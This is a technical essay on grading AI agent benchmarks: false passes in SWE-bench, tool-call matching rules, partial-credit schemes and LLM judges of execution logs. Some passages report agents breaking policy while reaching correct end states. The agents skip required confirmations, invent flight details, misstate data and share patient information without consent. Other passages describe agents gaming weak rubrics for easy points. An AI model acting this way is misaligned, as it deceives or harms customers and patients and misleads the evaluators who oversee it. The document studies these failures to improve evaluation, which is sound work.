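| Tests cover too little of the requested feature | false pass |

The reviewers disagreed most about tests that cover too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than both estimates.

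OpenAI has an interest in how these benchmarks rate its models, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the full set. The audit classified 15 to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable, in some cases because the tests required the exact class names the original developers had used.

Agents can still pass some "broken" tasks, however. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% (587 passes) in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. With the engineers' count of 249, the minimum is 105. Those passes could reflect weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated details, or memory of the original code. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that its tests are fair.

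### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Tests can also pass patches that don't work. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed without a correct patch on 5.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% in a smaller version, SWE-bench Lite. They also report that insufficient tests had made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applied a higher standard: whether the software's maintainers would merge the patches (accept them into the project). Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main comparison, METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, so the maintainers judged the ones that had passed.

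Maintainers can disagree about whether a patch is good, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers didn't know which patches were human-written. They accepted 68% of the human patches, and METR used that figure as the baseline. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher from the automated tests than from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

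These patches are false passes only if they didn't solve the issue or broke other code. The maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which SWE-bench was never meant to measure. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer normally would. The study shows that a SWE-bench score is a poor estimate of how much finished work an agent can deliver, but fewer than half of the passing patches fail to fix the issue.

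METR calculated its main figures on the assumption that the tests never reject a good patch. When maintainers checked rejected patches for 27 issues, they found valid ones for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, and chose tasks that a model kept failing. METR checked whether the tests had wrongly rejected any of a few particular patches. A result of 1 in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. When METR corrected for wrongly rejected patches, its results barely changed.

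### Rules for matching actions

An end state may not show how the agent reached it, so some graders also check the tool calls. These graders differ in how closely the log must follow the reference. Here is a short log from a version of the sales task in which the spreadsheet is already complete, next to the benchmark's reference actions.

| | Reference | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `make_chart(by="month", file="chart.png")` | `sum_cells(range="D2:D13")` |
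| 2 | `sum_cells(range="D2:D13")` | `make_chart(by="month", file="sales.png")` |
| 3 | `write_document(file="memo.docx")` | `write_document(file="memo.docx")` |
| 4 | `send_email(to="director", attach="memo.docx")` | `send_email(to="director", attach="memo.docx")` |
| 5 | | `send_email(to="director", attach="memo.docx")` |

The agent calculated the total before drawing the chart and gave the chart file a different name, but neither difference matters. It also sent the director the same memo twice, which is a real mistake. The grader's verdict depends on its matching rule and on whether it compares only the tools' names or their arguments as well.

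| Rule | The run passes if | Names only | Names and all arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence | the log has the same calls in the same order and nothing else | fail | fail |
| In-order | every reference call appears, in the reference order; extra calls are allowed | fail | fail |
| Any-order | every reference call appears, at least as often as in the reference; extra calls are allowed | pass | fail |
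| Set | the log and the reference contain the same distinct calls; order and repeats don't count | pass | fail |
| Required action | the memo went to the director | can't be checked | pass |
| Forbidden action | no email went to anyone else | can't be checked | pass |
| Limit on repeats | the agent sent at most one email | fail | fail |

In-order matching of names fails this run only because of the harmless change of order. If the agent had drawn the chart first, this rule would have passed the run despite the mistaken second email. Any-order matching and set matching of names both pass the run despite that mistake, and if they also compare all arguments, they fail it because of a file name. Only the limit on repeats fails the run solely because of the second email. If the agent had also searched the mailbox before starting, set matching would have failed the run for that harmless extra call,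 while any-order matching of names would still have passed it.

*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* gives a similar example. The reference action fills a tank with 20 units. The agent does this, then adds another 10. The log contains the required call, but the end state is wrong. The benchmark therefore checks the end state first and uses action matching only to measure the quality of the run.

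A practical grader has a rule for each argument and each call. An order number or an amount should match exactly, while the name of a temporary file can usually be anything. Banerjee and colleagues take this approach in CRM-Agent-Bench. For required actions, the grader counts only calls that succeeded. For forbidden actions, it counts all attempts, including those the tool refused, since an agent that tries to make a forbidden payment has broken the rule even if the bank's software stops it. A rule about order applies only to the tools it names, so the agent can make other calls in between.

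### How much a good reply can hide

Banerjee and colleagues also tested grading from the agent's reply alone. For the four systems in this comparison, this gave success rates 10.5 to 11 percentage points higher than the full set of checks. Most of the difference came from the action check, which alone turned 45 to 50 of the 555 tasks from passes into failures, or 8 to 9 points.

These figures measure disagreement with the benchmark's own checks, which may contain errors. Of the 555 tasks, 529 list expected actions, but only 200 check the end state. Before release, the developers confirmed that a reference solution could reach the required state for each task, but this doesn't show that the checks accept every other valid solution. Some of the runs that lost their pass may have completed the task in an unforeseen way. Banerjee and colleagues say that further validation by human experts is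 still in progress.

The results also show that a list of forbidden actions isn't enough by itself to establish whether an agent completed its task. Sixteen systems attempted the 165 tasks that contained a prohibition, for a total of 2,640 runs. The agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of the runs but passed all the checks in only 66.8%. In most of the failed runs, then, the agent did nothing forbidden. An agent that never acts would respect every prohibition, just as it passes τ-bench's impossible tasks.

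*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) grades the answer and the log separately. The tasks are questions about a simulated company, and the log score depends on whether the agent consulted the right evidence. An agent asked whether anyone wrote a report after an incident should search the places where such a report would be before answering "no". An agent asked what an employee could have known on 5 March shouldn't use a document from 12 March or one the employee had no permission to open.

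A combined score weights the two parts and applies a penalty for violations:

S = (w_a × answer score + w_t × log score) × (1 − v)²

The answer weight w_a and the log weight w_t add up to 1, and v is the rate of violations among the tool calls. For questions about what an employee could have known, w_a is 0.4 and w_t is 0.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only model tested, averaged 0.214 for its answers and 0.637 for its logs on these questions. The weighted average is 0.468, and a violation rate of 12.4% reduces it to 0.359.

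In Flynt's main example, the agent said that nobody had created a certain page on the company's internal wiki. The page existed, but the agent had never opened it. Two language models, given only the question and the agent's reply, scored the reply 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval gave the agent 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the log. The two judges had no reference answer, which makes the contrast less impressive. Ordinary answer matching would have caught the mistake without reading the log. The answer was wrong in all three of Flynt's detailed cases, so none shows a correct answer from invalid evidence, which is the failure the framework is mainly meant to catch.

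A test without tools gives a stronger reason to check the log. The same model scored 0.487 on the questions about missing reports and events when it had no access to the company's files, and 0.359 when it could search them. An agent can evidently get many of these answers right without any evidence, so the answer score alone doesn't show whether it searched properly or guessed.

The formula's penalty also needs checking before anyone copies it. In one of the three cases, the agent opened documents that the employee wasn't allowed to see. Flynt counts seven violations, but the published score of 0.230 is what the formula gives with no penalty.

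### Correct end states reached by breaking the rules

Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start that an agent might pass τ-bench without really succeeding. The shop's policy requires the agent to ask the customer to confirm before it returns an item, but if the agent skips this step and returns the correct item, the database will still match the expected end state.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) investigated how often this happens in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models on τ-bench, four times per task, and had GPT-5 review the logs against six criteria. Four concern procedure: whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether it described the policy correctly, whether it did what it claimed to have done, and whether it reported data accurately. The other two are whether it respected the customer's wishes and whether it answered their questions. A passing run still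 counted as a pass only if it met all six.

| Success rate | Retail, τ-bench's grader | Retail, with the six criteria | Airline, τ-bench's grader | Airline, with the six criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes involved at least one violation. The ranking also changed. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on end states but was well behind it under the stricter standard. The share of retail tasks that GPT-5 completed properly in all four runs fell from 58% to 24%.

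Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that lost their pass and confirmed 94 to 95% of the violations GPT-5 had flagged, depending on the model. That is good precision, but they didn't do the same for the runs that kept their pass, so the number of violations GPT-5 missed is unknown. GPT-5 also graded its own runs, which may have made it look better in the comparison.

More than half of Mistral-Large-3's violations in the airline tasks were false statements about the policy or the data, such as invented flight details, rather than forbidden actions. A customer who is told the wrong refund amount has reason to complain even when the database is correct. But the six criteria give a small misstatement the same weight as an unauthorised refund, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future.

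Their review also found faults in τ-bench. In some tasks, one check accepted a legitimate alternative solution but the database comparison failed it. In others, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent then had no chance to carry it out, and some of these runs passed by accident.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, shows the same pattern. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 254 of those 921. In 164 of the 254, they lacked a necessary permission. The most common violation across all runs was sharing a patient's information without consent. Claude Opus 5 completed the highest share of cases, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of them. GPT-5.6 Terra broke a rule in 14% of the cases it completed.

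The number of violations found depends heavily on which rules the grader includes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on τ²-Bench and found a violation in 48 of them, or 83%. One very common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the system's instructions forbid but which may make no difference to the customer. The 83% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs broke a rule that mattered.

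### Outcome, process or both

The main argument for grading only outcomes is that agents can complete a task in different valid ways. Each required step adds a chance of failing a run that succeeded, and the risk grows as agents find more inventive solutions. Checks on the end state are also usually simple programs, while many procedural rules need a language model to interpret them. Language models used as judges make errors, such as missing forbidden changes to data (see the section on judges).

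Some harm doesn't show in the end state. If an agent reads a confidential file or tells one customer about another's order, the database doesn't change. A correct result in a benchmark can also hide a risk that would matter in real use. The simulated customer in τ-bench has fixed wishes, so an agent that guesses correctly without asking the customer to confirm still gets the right result. Real customers change their minds or express themselves badly, so the same habit would sometimes produce the wrong order.

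The arguments for grading outcomes are strongest as objections to requiring particular steps, but rules about permission, privacy and honesty give good reason to grade the process too. A grader can accommodate both by letting the agent choose its steps and checking only the rules that the agent was given and whose violation would matter to someone. It should check the end state wherever the harm would show there, including in records that should not have changed. In the sales task, that means checking the spreadsheet and the director's mailbox, and searching the log for emails to customers.

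It is better to publish the two verdicts separately, because a single combined rate would hide which check an agent had failed. *CXBench* (2026), which covers regulated customer service, reports them separately. For a disputed bank payment, one check tests whether the agent filed the dispute with the right details, and another tests whether it made the required disclosures first. A bank may need both, while a researcher studying planning may care mainly about the first.

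Process checks need testing as much as end-state checks do. *ContractEval* (2026) starts from logs that people have verified as correct and introduces one fault at a time, such as a missing step, two steps in the wrong order or an extra action, so the developer knows what the grader should find. Unaltered logs test for false alarms. Adding correct logs that reach the goal by unusual routes would also show whether the grader fails good work because it is unfamiliar.

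## Awarding partial credit

The simplest way to combine a grader's checks on the answer, the end state and the log is to pass a run only if every check succeeds. On a long task, this rule gives 0 both to an agent that did nothing and to one that made a single mistake near the end. Partial credit distinguishes the two, but it can give a high score to unusable work.

### One comparison for dozens of steps

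*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to the desktop benchmark OSWorld, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Tasks in the original took about two minutes, and its graders either passed or failed each run. The developers split the grading of the longer tasks into checkpoints, an average of 27.25 parts per task that the grader scores separately.

Task 010 still gives no partial credit. The agent has to search its email for the genuine approval letter, ignoring the decoys, then draw up a checklist covering ten files. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Graders?*, a post from the data company Scale AI, that the grader makes one comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. An agent that found the letter but got one entry wrong would score the same as one that never opened the mailbox. On the public leaderboard, a leading model has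 0 on this task and two weaker models have 1.

The score of 0 doesn't show whether the leading model chose the wrong letter or formatted a cell differently, and a developer would fix those two faults in different ways. Some checklists are useless with one wrong entry, though, and one task isn't enough to tell which model is better.

### Seven ways to score the same run

Suppose the sales task has 20 criteria: one for the total stated in the memo, 12 for the rows of the spreadsheet, three for conduct and four for the rest of the memo. Agent A meets 19 of them, but its memo gives the total as $42,850 instead of $48,250. Agent B meets 14. It states the right total and breaks no rules of conduct, but it enters the wrong date for four orders, and its memo is two pages long, with chart labels too small to read.

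| Scheme | Score for a run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 if the run meets every criterion, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of checkpoints | criteria met / all criteria | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Completion bonus | ½ × share + ½ × all-or-nothing score | 0.475 | 0.35 |
| Weighted rubric | sum of the weights of the criteria met (here 0.4 for the total, with the other 19 sharing 0.6 equally) | 0.60 | 0.81 |
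| Rubric tree | average within each of the four groups, then average the groups | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Cap | share, but at most 0.5 if the total is wrong | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Gate | share, but 0 if the total is wrong | 0 | 0.70 |

Agent A scores higher under two of the schemes, Agent B scores higher under four, and they tie under all-or-nothing scoring. Most directors would probably prefer B's memo because its faults are visible, while the fault in A's is not.

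TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark set in a simulated software company, uses the completion bonus. An unfinished run scores below 0.5, so finishing the last step is worth more than all the earlier ones together. The bonus halves the scores of unfinished runs but leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't help with Agent A's wrong total.

PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, uses rubric trees that divide each paper's results into smaller and smaller requirements until a grader can pass or fail each one. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the branches below it, up to a single score at the root. This makes a rubric with hundreds of items manageable, but the shape of the tree also sets the weights. In the sales example, the total counts for a quarter of the score because it has its own branch, while each spreadsheet row counts for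 1/48.

The cap, a ceiling on the score, comes from *UniClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for general assistants. Its checkpoint weights total 1.00, and its graders add up the weights an agent earns before applying any caps listed in the task file. A gate is a cap of zero. Caps suit serious errors that leave some of the work usable.

### The rules of OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam

OSWorld 2.0 compares the final state of the computer with all the checkpoints, in no fixed order, so agents can take different routes. The developers use programs for most checks. Language models acting as judges account for 11.53% of the total score and for no more than half of any one task. A run counts as complete only at 1.00, with every checkpoint met, as *AgentTime* (2026), a study that reuses the benchmark, sets out. *RSIAgent* (2026), which also uses it, gives formulas for the two figures that researchers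 usually report. For N tasks with scores s₁ to s_N between 0 and 1:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with a score of exactly 1) / N

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of professional work that they built with more than 250 experts. Each type of task has its own grading code, which returns a score from 0 to 1. The code combines its checks in one of four ways: a gate followed by a score (the most common), a weighted rubric, the average of several yes-or-no questions, or the average over pairs of submitted and reference files.

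In one manufacturing task, the agent prepares cutting paths for a machine tool. If the tool collides with something in the simulation, the score is 0. Otherwise the grader compares points on the surface of the simulated part with the reference part:

score = 0.70 × share of points within 0.3 mm + 0.30 × share of points within 2.0 mm

A point within 0.3 mm is also within 2.0 mm, so it earns full credit. A point between the two limits earns 0.30.

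A music task shows how severe a gate can be. The agent has to transcribe an orchestral recording and deliver a printable score, a MIDI file (a digital record of the notes) and a screenshot of the notation software. Pitch, rhythm, dynamics and instruments make up 90% of the marks, and the MIDI file contains all four. One run produced the MIDI file but apparently not the other two, and it received a 0. The gate for the printable score is reasonable, since a musician who asked for one would have nothing to print. But the screenshot is only evidence of how the agent worked, so its absence seems a poor reason to discard an otherwise complete transcription.

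Agents' Last Exam also sorts scores into three bands, and a pass requires full credit. Sun and colleagues' examples label scores of 0.333, 0.429 and 0.476 as partial and scores of 0 as failures. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on the benchmark and examined 97 tasks whose graders they could rerun. Each agent had 25 to 37 partial scores, which all-or-nothing grading would turn into zeros.

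However, the band from a single run is not very stable. Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 tasks five times with each agent. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks received more than one band.

### When the ranking changes

Published results contain reversals like the one between Agents A and B. The last pair below comes from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a later version of the benchmark with 122 public tasks.

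| Benchmark | Agent | Tasks completed | Mean partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, several tool calls per step | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam, easiest tier | GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 in the ALE-Claw scaffold | 32.8% | 67.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex scaffold | 30.3% | 48.4% |
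| | MiniMax M3.1 Flash in the Codex scaffold | 29.5% | 58.9% |

These reversals are less dramatic than they look because the agents in each pair are close on at least one measure. On OSWorld 2.0, the partial scores differ by 0.6 points. On v1.1, the completion rates of 30.3% and 29.5% represent 37 and 36 tasks, so the order by completion depends on a single task. A reader who sees only one column could miss a large difference in the other.

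GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3.1 Flash complete almost the same number of tasks, but on the tasks they don't complete, Sol averages about 26% and MiniMax about 42%. These averages can be calculated from the two columns because a completed task scores 100%. Sol's unfinished work either contained less that was right or hit more gates, but the leaderboard doesn't show which.

On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 tends to make partial progress on more tasks than Opus 4.7 but completes fewer. In a separate analysis of one run per task, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the stronger agents' partial scores fell in a narrow range, from about 41% to 54%, while their completion rates ran from 8% to 20%. When a model generated six times as much text, its partial score rose by about five points. Completion rates have since risen, and Snorkel AI lists 44.3% for Claude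 Opus 5.

When partial scores and completion rates rank models differently, a completion bonus wouldn't consistently favor either measure. Averaged over a benchmark, the score with the bonus is the midpoint of the two columns. It puts Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.5, by 33.6 to 31.3, as the completion rates do, but it puts MiniMax ahead of Sol, by 44.2 to 39.4, as the partial scores do.

### Scale AI's corrupted numbers

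Agent A's score of 0.95 is an invented example, but Shi and colleagues found the same problem in real graders. Scale AI had used coding models to write 603 grading programs, and every one gave its task's reference solution a score of 1.0. The team then took the finished documents from 38 office tasks, in fields such as finance, law and engineering, changed the most important number in each, and graded them again.

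None of the 38 graders failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five still gave it a score of 1.0. The other 13 detected the error, but averaging reduced its effect, so their scores fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

Averaging explains about a third of the failures, and missing or weak checks explain the rest. The 13 graders checked the number but gave it too little weight. With equal weights, one failed criterion out of n lowers a perfect score by 1/n, so a drop of 10.7% corresponds to about nine criteria and a drop of 0.4% to 250. A gate on the key number would have fixed all 13, but none of the other 25, which either never checked the number or checked it too loosely to detect the change.

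The result is more believable because Scale AI was reporting mistakes in its own graders. It shows that a score of 1.0 for the reference solution is weak evidence that a grader works. But the graders were machine-written programs for the company's training tasks, so the test doesn't show how often graders in public benchmarks make the same error. The section on auditing returns to corruption as a routine test.

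### Credit for work the agent didn't do

Some criteria are met before the agent starts. For example, a sales spreadsheet that the agent is asked to edit may already open without errors, have the right column headings and contain last quarter's figures. If the rubric gives a point for each, an agent that submits the file unchanged earns all three points. Shi and colleagues found that blank templates and unedited originals could score over 80% under weak criteria. Criteria that search for certain phrases can also reward an agent for copying the instructions into its report.

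A developer can find this fault by grading the starting files. If they score 0.80, a run that scores 0.90 has done only half of the remaining work:

(0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5

Rescaling this way makes sense only if the task requires a change. It doesn't suit τ-bench's impossible requests, where leaving the database alone is correct. Removing the free points from the rubric is usually cleaner. A condition such as "last quarter's figures are unchanged" still matters, but it works better as a gate or a deduction, so that an agent can lose marks for breaking it but can't earn any by doing nothing.

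**Repeated facts** also inflate scores, though less obviously. Shi and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to turn messy data into a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides. The rubric checked the same figures in all three, so one correct calculation earned credit three times, and one mistake would have lost credit three times. The team merged the repeated criteria and scored formatting separately from correctness. To test whether the slides agree with the spreadsheet, a benchmark can use one criterion for consistency and another for the figure itself. The section on multimodal judges covers further problems with averaging across different types of output.

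Checkpoints can also depend on each other. If an agent in the sales task misses one August order, it fails the checkpoints for that row and the total, and probably the one for the chart. If it can't open the mailbox at all, it fails nearly every checkpoint, and the score doesn't measure its ability to write a memo. Twenty-seven checkpoints can therefore provide much less information than 27 independent tests.

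One remedy is to recompute later results from the agent's own earlier ones, as an exam marker does when a student makes an early mistake but works correctly from there. Shi and colleagues also recompute results from the submitted work, though mainly to stop agents from copying expected answers. The agent that missed an order would lose credit for that row but keep the credit for adding up the rest. This measures skill more fairly, but the director still receives a wrong total. A grader can therefore give credit for the method and still require the true total for a pass.

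Weights are partly arbitrary even when experts choose them. The machining formula gives 70% of the weight to the share of points within 0.3 mm and 30% to the share within 2.0 mm. Suppose one part has 80% of its points within 0.3 mm and 82% within 2.0 mm, while another has 70% within 0.3 mm and 100% within 2.0 mm. The first part scores higher, 0.806 to 0.790, but with equal weights the second would score higher, 0.85 to 0.81. Someone who needs the part to fit might well choose the second, since nearly a fifth of the first part's surface is off by more than 2 mm.

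Both benchmarks have reviewers check the scoring before a task is accepted. OSWorld 2.0's reviewers check that the weights are balanced and that each checkpoint reflects real progress. They also look for checks that are too narrow. For instance, a grader that tests only the stops on a walking route would accept a driving route. Reviewers catch careless weights, but they can't show that 0.70 is better than 0.60. A more useful test is to recalculate the ranking with several reasonable sets of weights. If two agents change places, the benchmark hasn't established which is better.

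### Strict scoring also makes mistakes

All-or-nothing scoring also puts agents in the wrong order, even though it gives Agent A the 0 it arguably deserves. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

If each of 27 checks has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting correct work, independently of the others, a perfect run passes all of them with probability 0.99²⁷, or 76%. All-or-nothing scoring therefore fails about a quarter of perfect runs, while their average partial score is 99%. All-or-nothing scoring is less prone to false passes, because a run with several faults passes only if the grader misses all of them.

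Brittle checks cause such rejections in practice. In OSWorld 2.0's task 018, the agent schedules a meeting by email and calendar. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent that books the meeting with a small difference in timing or format scores zero, the same as an agent that never tried.

All-or-nothing scoring also cannot distinguish agents when none of them completes a task. In the June 2026 results for OSWorld 2.0, no model completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. In the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, many agents completed none of the 38 tasks, yet their mean scores ranged from 0 to 11.2%. Some of that difference may come from credit for easy criteria, but their identical 0% completion rates hide any real difference between them.

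Gates share the weakness of strict scoring to a lesser degree. Sediqin and colleagues found 1,078 of them in the graders for Agents' Last Exam, or roughly ten per task. They divide gates into three kinds:

- critical gates, which protect the work itself, such as a required value
- process gates, which enforce a rule about method, such as using a particular simulator
- administrative gates, which concern packaging, such as a missing field in a file.

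An administrative gate is the hardest to defend, because correct work can score 0. Sediqin and colleagues searched for runs that had the right values and failed only because of packaging rules that the task didn't state. They found none for any of the eight agents they eventually tested, because every candidate also had wrong values. This is good evidence that packaging gates rarely do harm in this benchmark. It doesn't cover formats that the task did specify, because the study counts gates on those formats as critical.

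### Matching the scheme to the purpose

A company that wants to use an agent's work without checking it should look at the completion rate, or at a score with gates on the facts that matter most. Gates are most useful for errors that a reader wouldn't notice. The director can see that Agent B's chart is hard to read, but would probably repeat Agent A's wrong total to the board.

All-or-nothing scoring undervalues an agent's work if a person will check and finish it. In that case, the most useful weights would reflect how long each fault takes to find and fix. Correcting Agent A's total takes seconds, but finding the error means adding up the orders again. Neither OSWorld 2.0 nor Agents' Last Exam measures repair time, so their partial scores don't measure the share of a worker's time that an agent saves.

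Researchers who compare agents on tasks that few agents finish need partial credit, preferably reported with the results for each checkpoint. Unlike a single average, those results show where runs fail. Arranging the rubric as a tree helps when it is long and its parts differ in importance, and a completion bonus suits a leaderboard that shows only one number.

Training needs even finer scores, because an agent that gets 0 for every attempt can't learn which attempts came closer. But an agent trained on a plain average can raise its score by getting the easy points while the key figure stays wrong. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend gates on core facts and separate scores for everything else. The gates need to be few and well tested, or they bring back the zeros that partial credit was meant to avoid.

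A public benchmark should report the completion rate and the mean partial score side by side, as Snorkel AI's leaderboard does. If the developers also publish the result of every criterion and gate, readers can apply their own weights and see whether the ranking changes.

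## Language models as judges of execution logs

Programs can't check every item in a rubric. A language model usually has to judge whether a memo explains its figures clearly, for example. Companies that run agents for real customers rely on these judges even more, because nobody has stored the correct end state for a live request. A judge's errors depend on both the underlying model and how the judge is set up.

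### What the judge gets to read

A long run can produce more text and screenshots than a model handles reliably, so designers have to choose what to show it. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebJudge, in which a model lists the task's key requirements, rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and then judges the run from the requirements, the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares WebJudge with an older judge from the WebVoyager benchmark and with its own design, the Universal Verifier.

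| Judge | Screenshots | Agent's actions | Agent's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | all, or the last 30 if there are too many | no | yes |
| WebJudge | those most relevant to the task | yes | no |
| Universal Verifier | those most relevant to each criterion | yes | yes |

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because agents often make false statements there. As a result, it can't detect when an agent fails to report what it found. In one of Rosset and colleagues' runs, for example, the agent found the list of neighbourhood maps that the user wanted but never passed it on.

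Shortening a log can also remove information the judge needs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested safeguards in which a second model checked each change to a shop's database before the agent made it. This model received only the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages. In one run it rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. The order's status began at character 950 of the tool result. In the retail tasks, 59% of tool results were longer than 800 characters.

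### The question, the verdict and the vote

The simplest judges give one verdict on the whole run, which is whether the agent completed the task. Others score a rubric, often one written by a language model. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the improvement in their judge, the Universal Verifier. Their early rubrics contained requirements that were not part of the task. When the task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and the artists' songs on Spotify, the rubric also required ticket details and links. When a single model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, the model tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. The Universal Verifier therefore writes its rubric from the task alone, before it reads the log.

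It then picks the best screenshots for each criterion and scores the rubric twice, with and without them, to expose claims the screenshots don't support. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as an item in the shopping cart that the user never requested. The judge gives a process score between 0 and 1 and a pass or fail for the outcome. An agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login wall gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. Judging one typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

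Designers also have to turn the model's reply into a verdict. NNetNav, another web judge, rates runs from 1 to 5 and passes those that score 4 or 5. Im's judge returns pass or fail with a reason, and a reply that the software can't parse counts as a fail.

Many designers call the model several times and combine the replies. If each call is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). But if the model misreads the log in the same way every time, extra calls don't help. The result also depends on how ties are counted. Im calls the judge twice and counts a split as a pass, so a run fails only if both verdicts are "fail".

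### AgentRewardBench and the judges of early 2025

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested 12 judges against human experts. The dataset contains 1,302 runs by four models on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks, including WebArena. Six experts, all web-agent researchers, read the logs and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself without making progress. A second expert also reviewed one agent's WebArena runs and, in 89.3% of them, agreed with the first on whether the agent had succeeded.

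| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav's design, with Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge exceeded 70% precision, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had actually failed. The rule-based checks made fewer false passes but rejected 44% of the successful runs, often because of wording. For example, one WebArena rule failed an agent because it gave the answer, Acadia National Park, in a full sentence.

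The two kinds of error shifted the published success rates in opposite directions. On WebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3%, while the rules gave it 25.6% and the GPT-4o judge gave it 50.0%. Two different kinds of grader can also agree and both be wrong. The rules and the judge both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored it nine points lower.

Judges were far worse at spotting side effects. When GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

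All of these judges used models that were current in early 2025, so 70% is not a ceiling for later ones.

### A better judge, and mistakes in the human labels

A year later, Rosset and colleagues tested their Universal Verifier on two sets of runs with human labels. They had used the first set, of 140 runs, to develop the judge, so the second set, of 106 runs labeled by outside annotators, is the fairer test. The table gives the results for the second set, with false passes as a share of the runs the annotators marked as failures and false fails as a share of those they marked as passes.

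| Judge | Model | False passes | False fails | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

With its original model, WebJudge matched the human verdict on 64% of these runs, well below the roughly 85% agreement that Xue and colleagues reported on their own data.

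When all three judges used GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier still had far fewer false passes, which supports Rosset and colleagues' conclusion that its advantage comes from the design and not the model. But the model matters more than they suggest. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 raised the kappa of WebVoyager's judge from 0.13 to 0.36, about halfway to the Universal Verifier's 0.58.

The Universal Verifier also marked nearly a third of the real successes as failures. Its false-pass rate was 8%, but because most runs failed, the published figures imply that only about 60% of its passes were real successes. That precision is lower than the best on AgentRewardBench, but the two results come from different tasks with different success rates, so precision alone can't show which judge is better.

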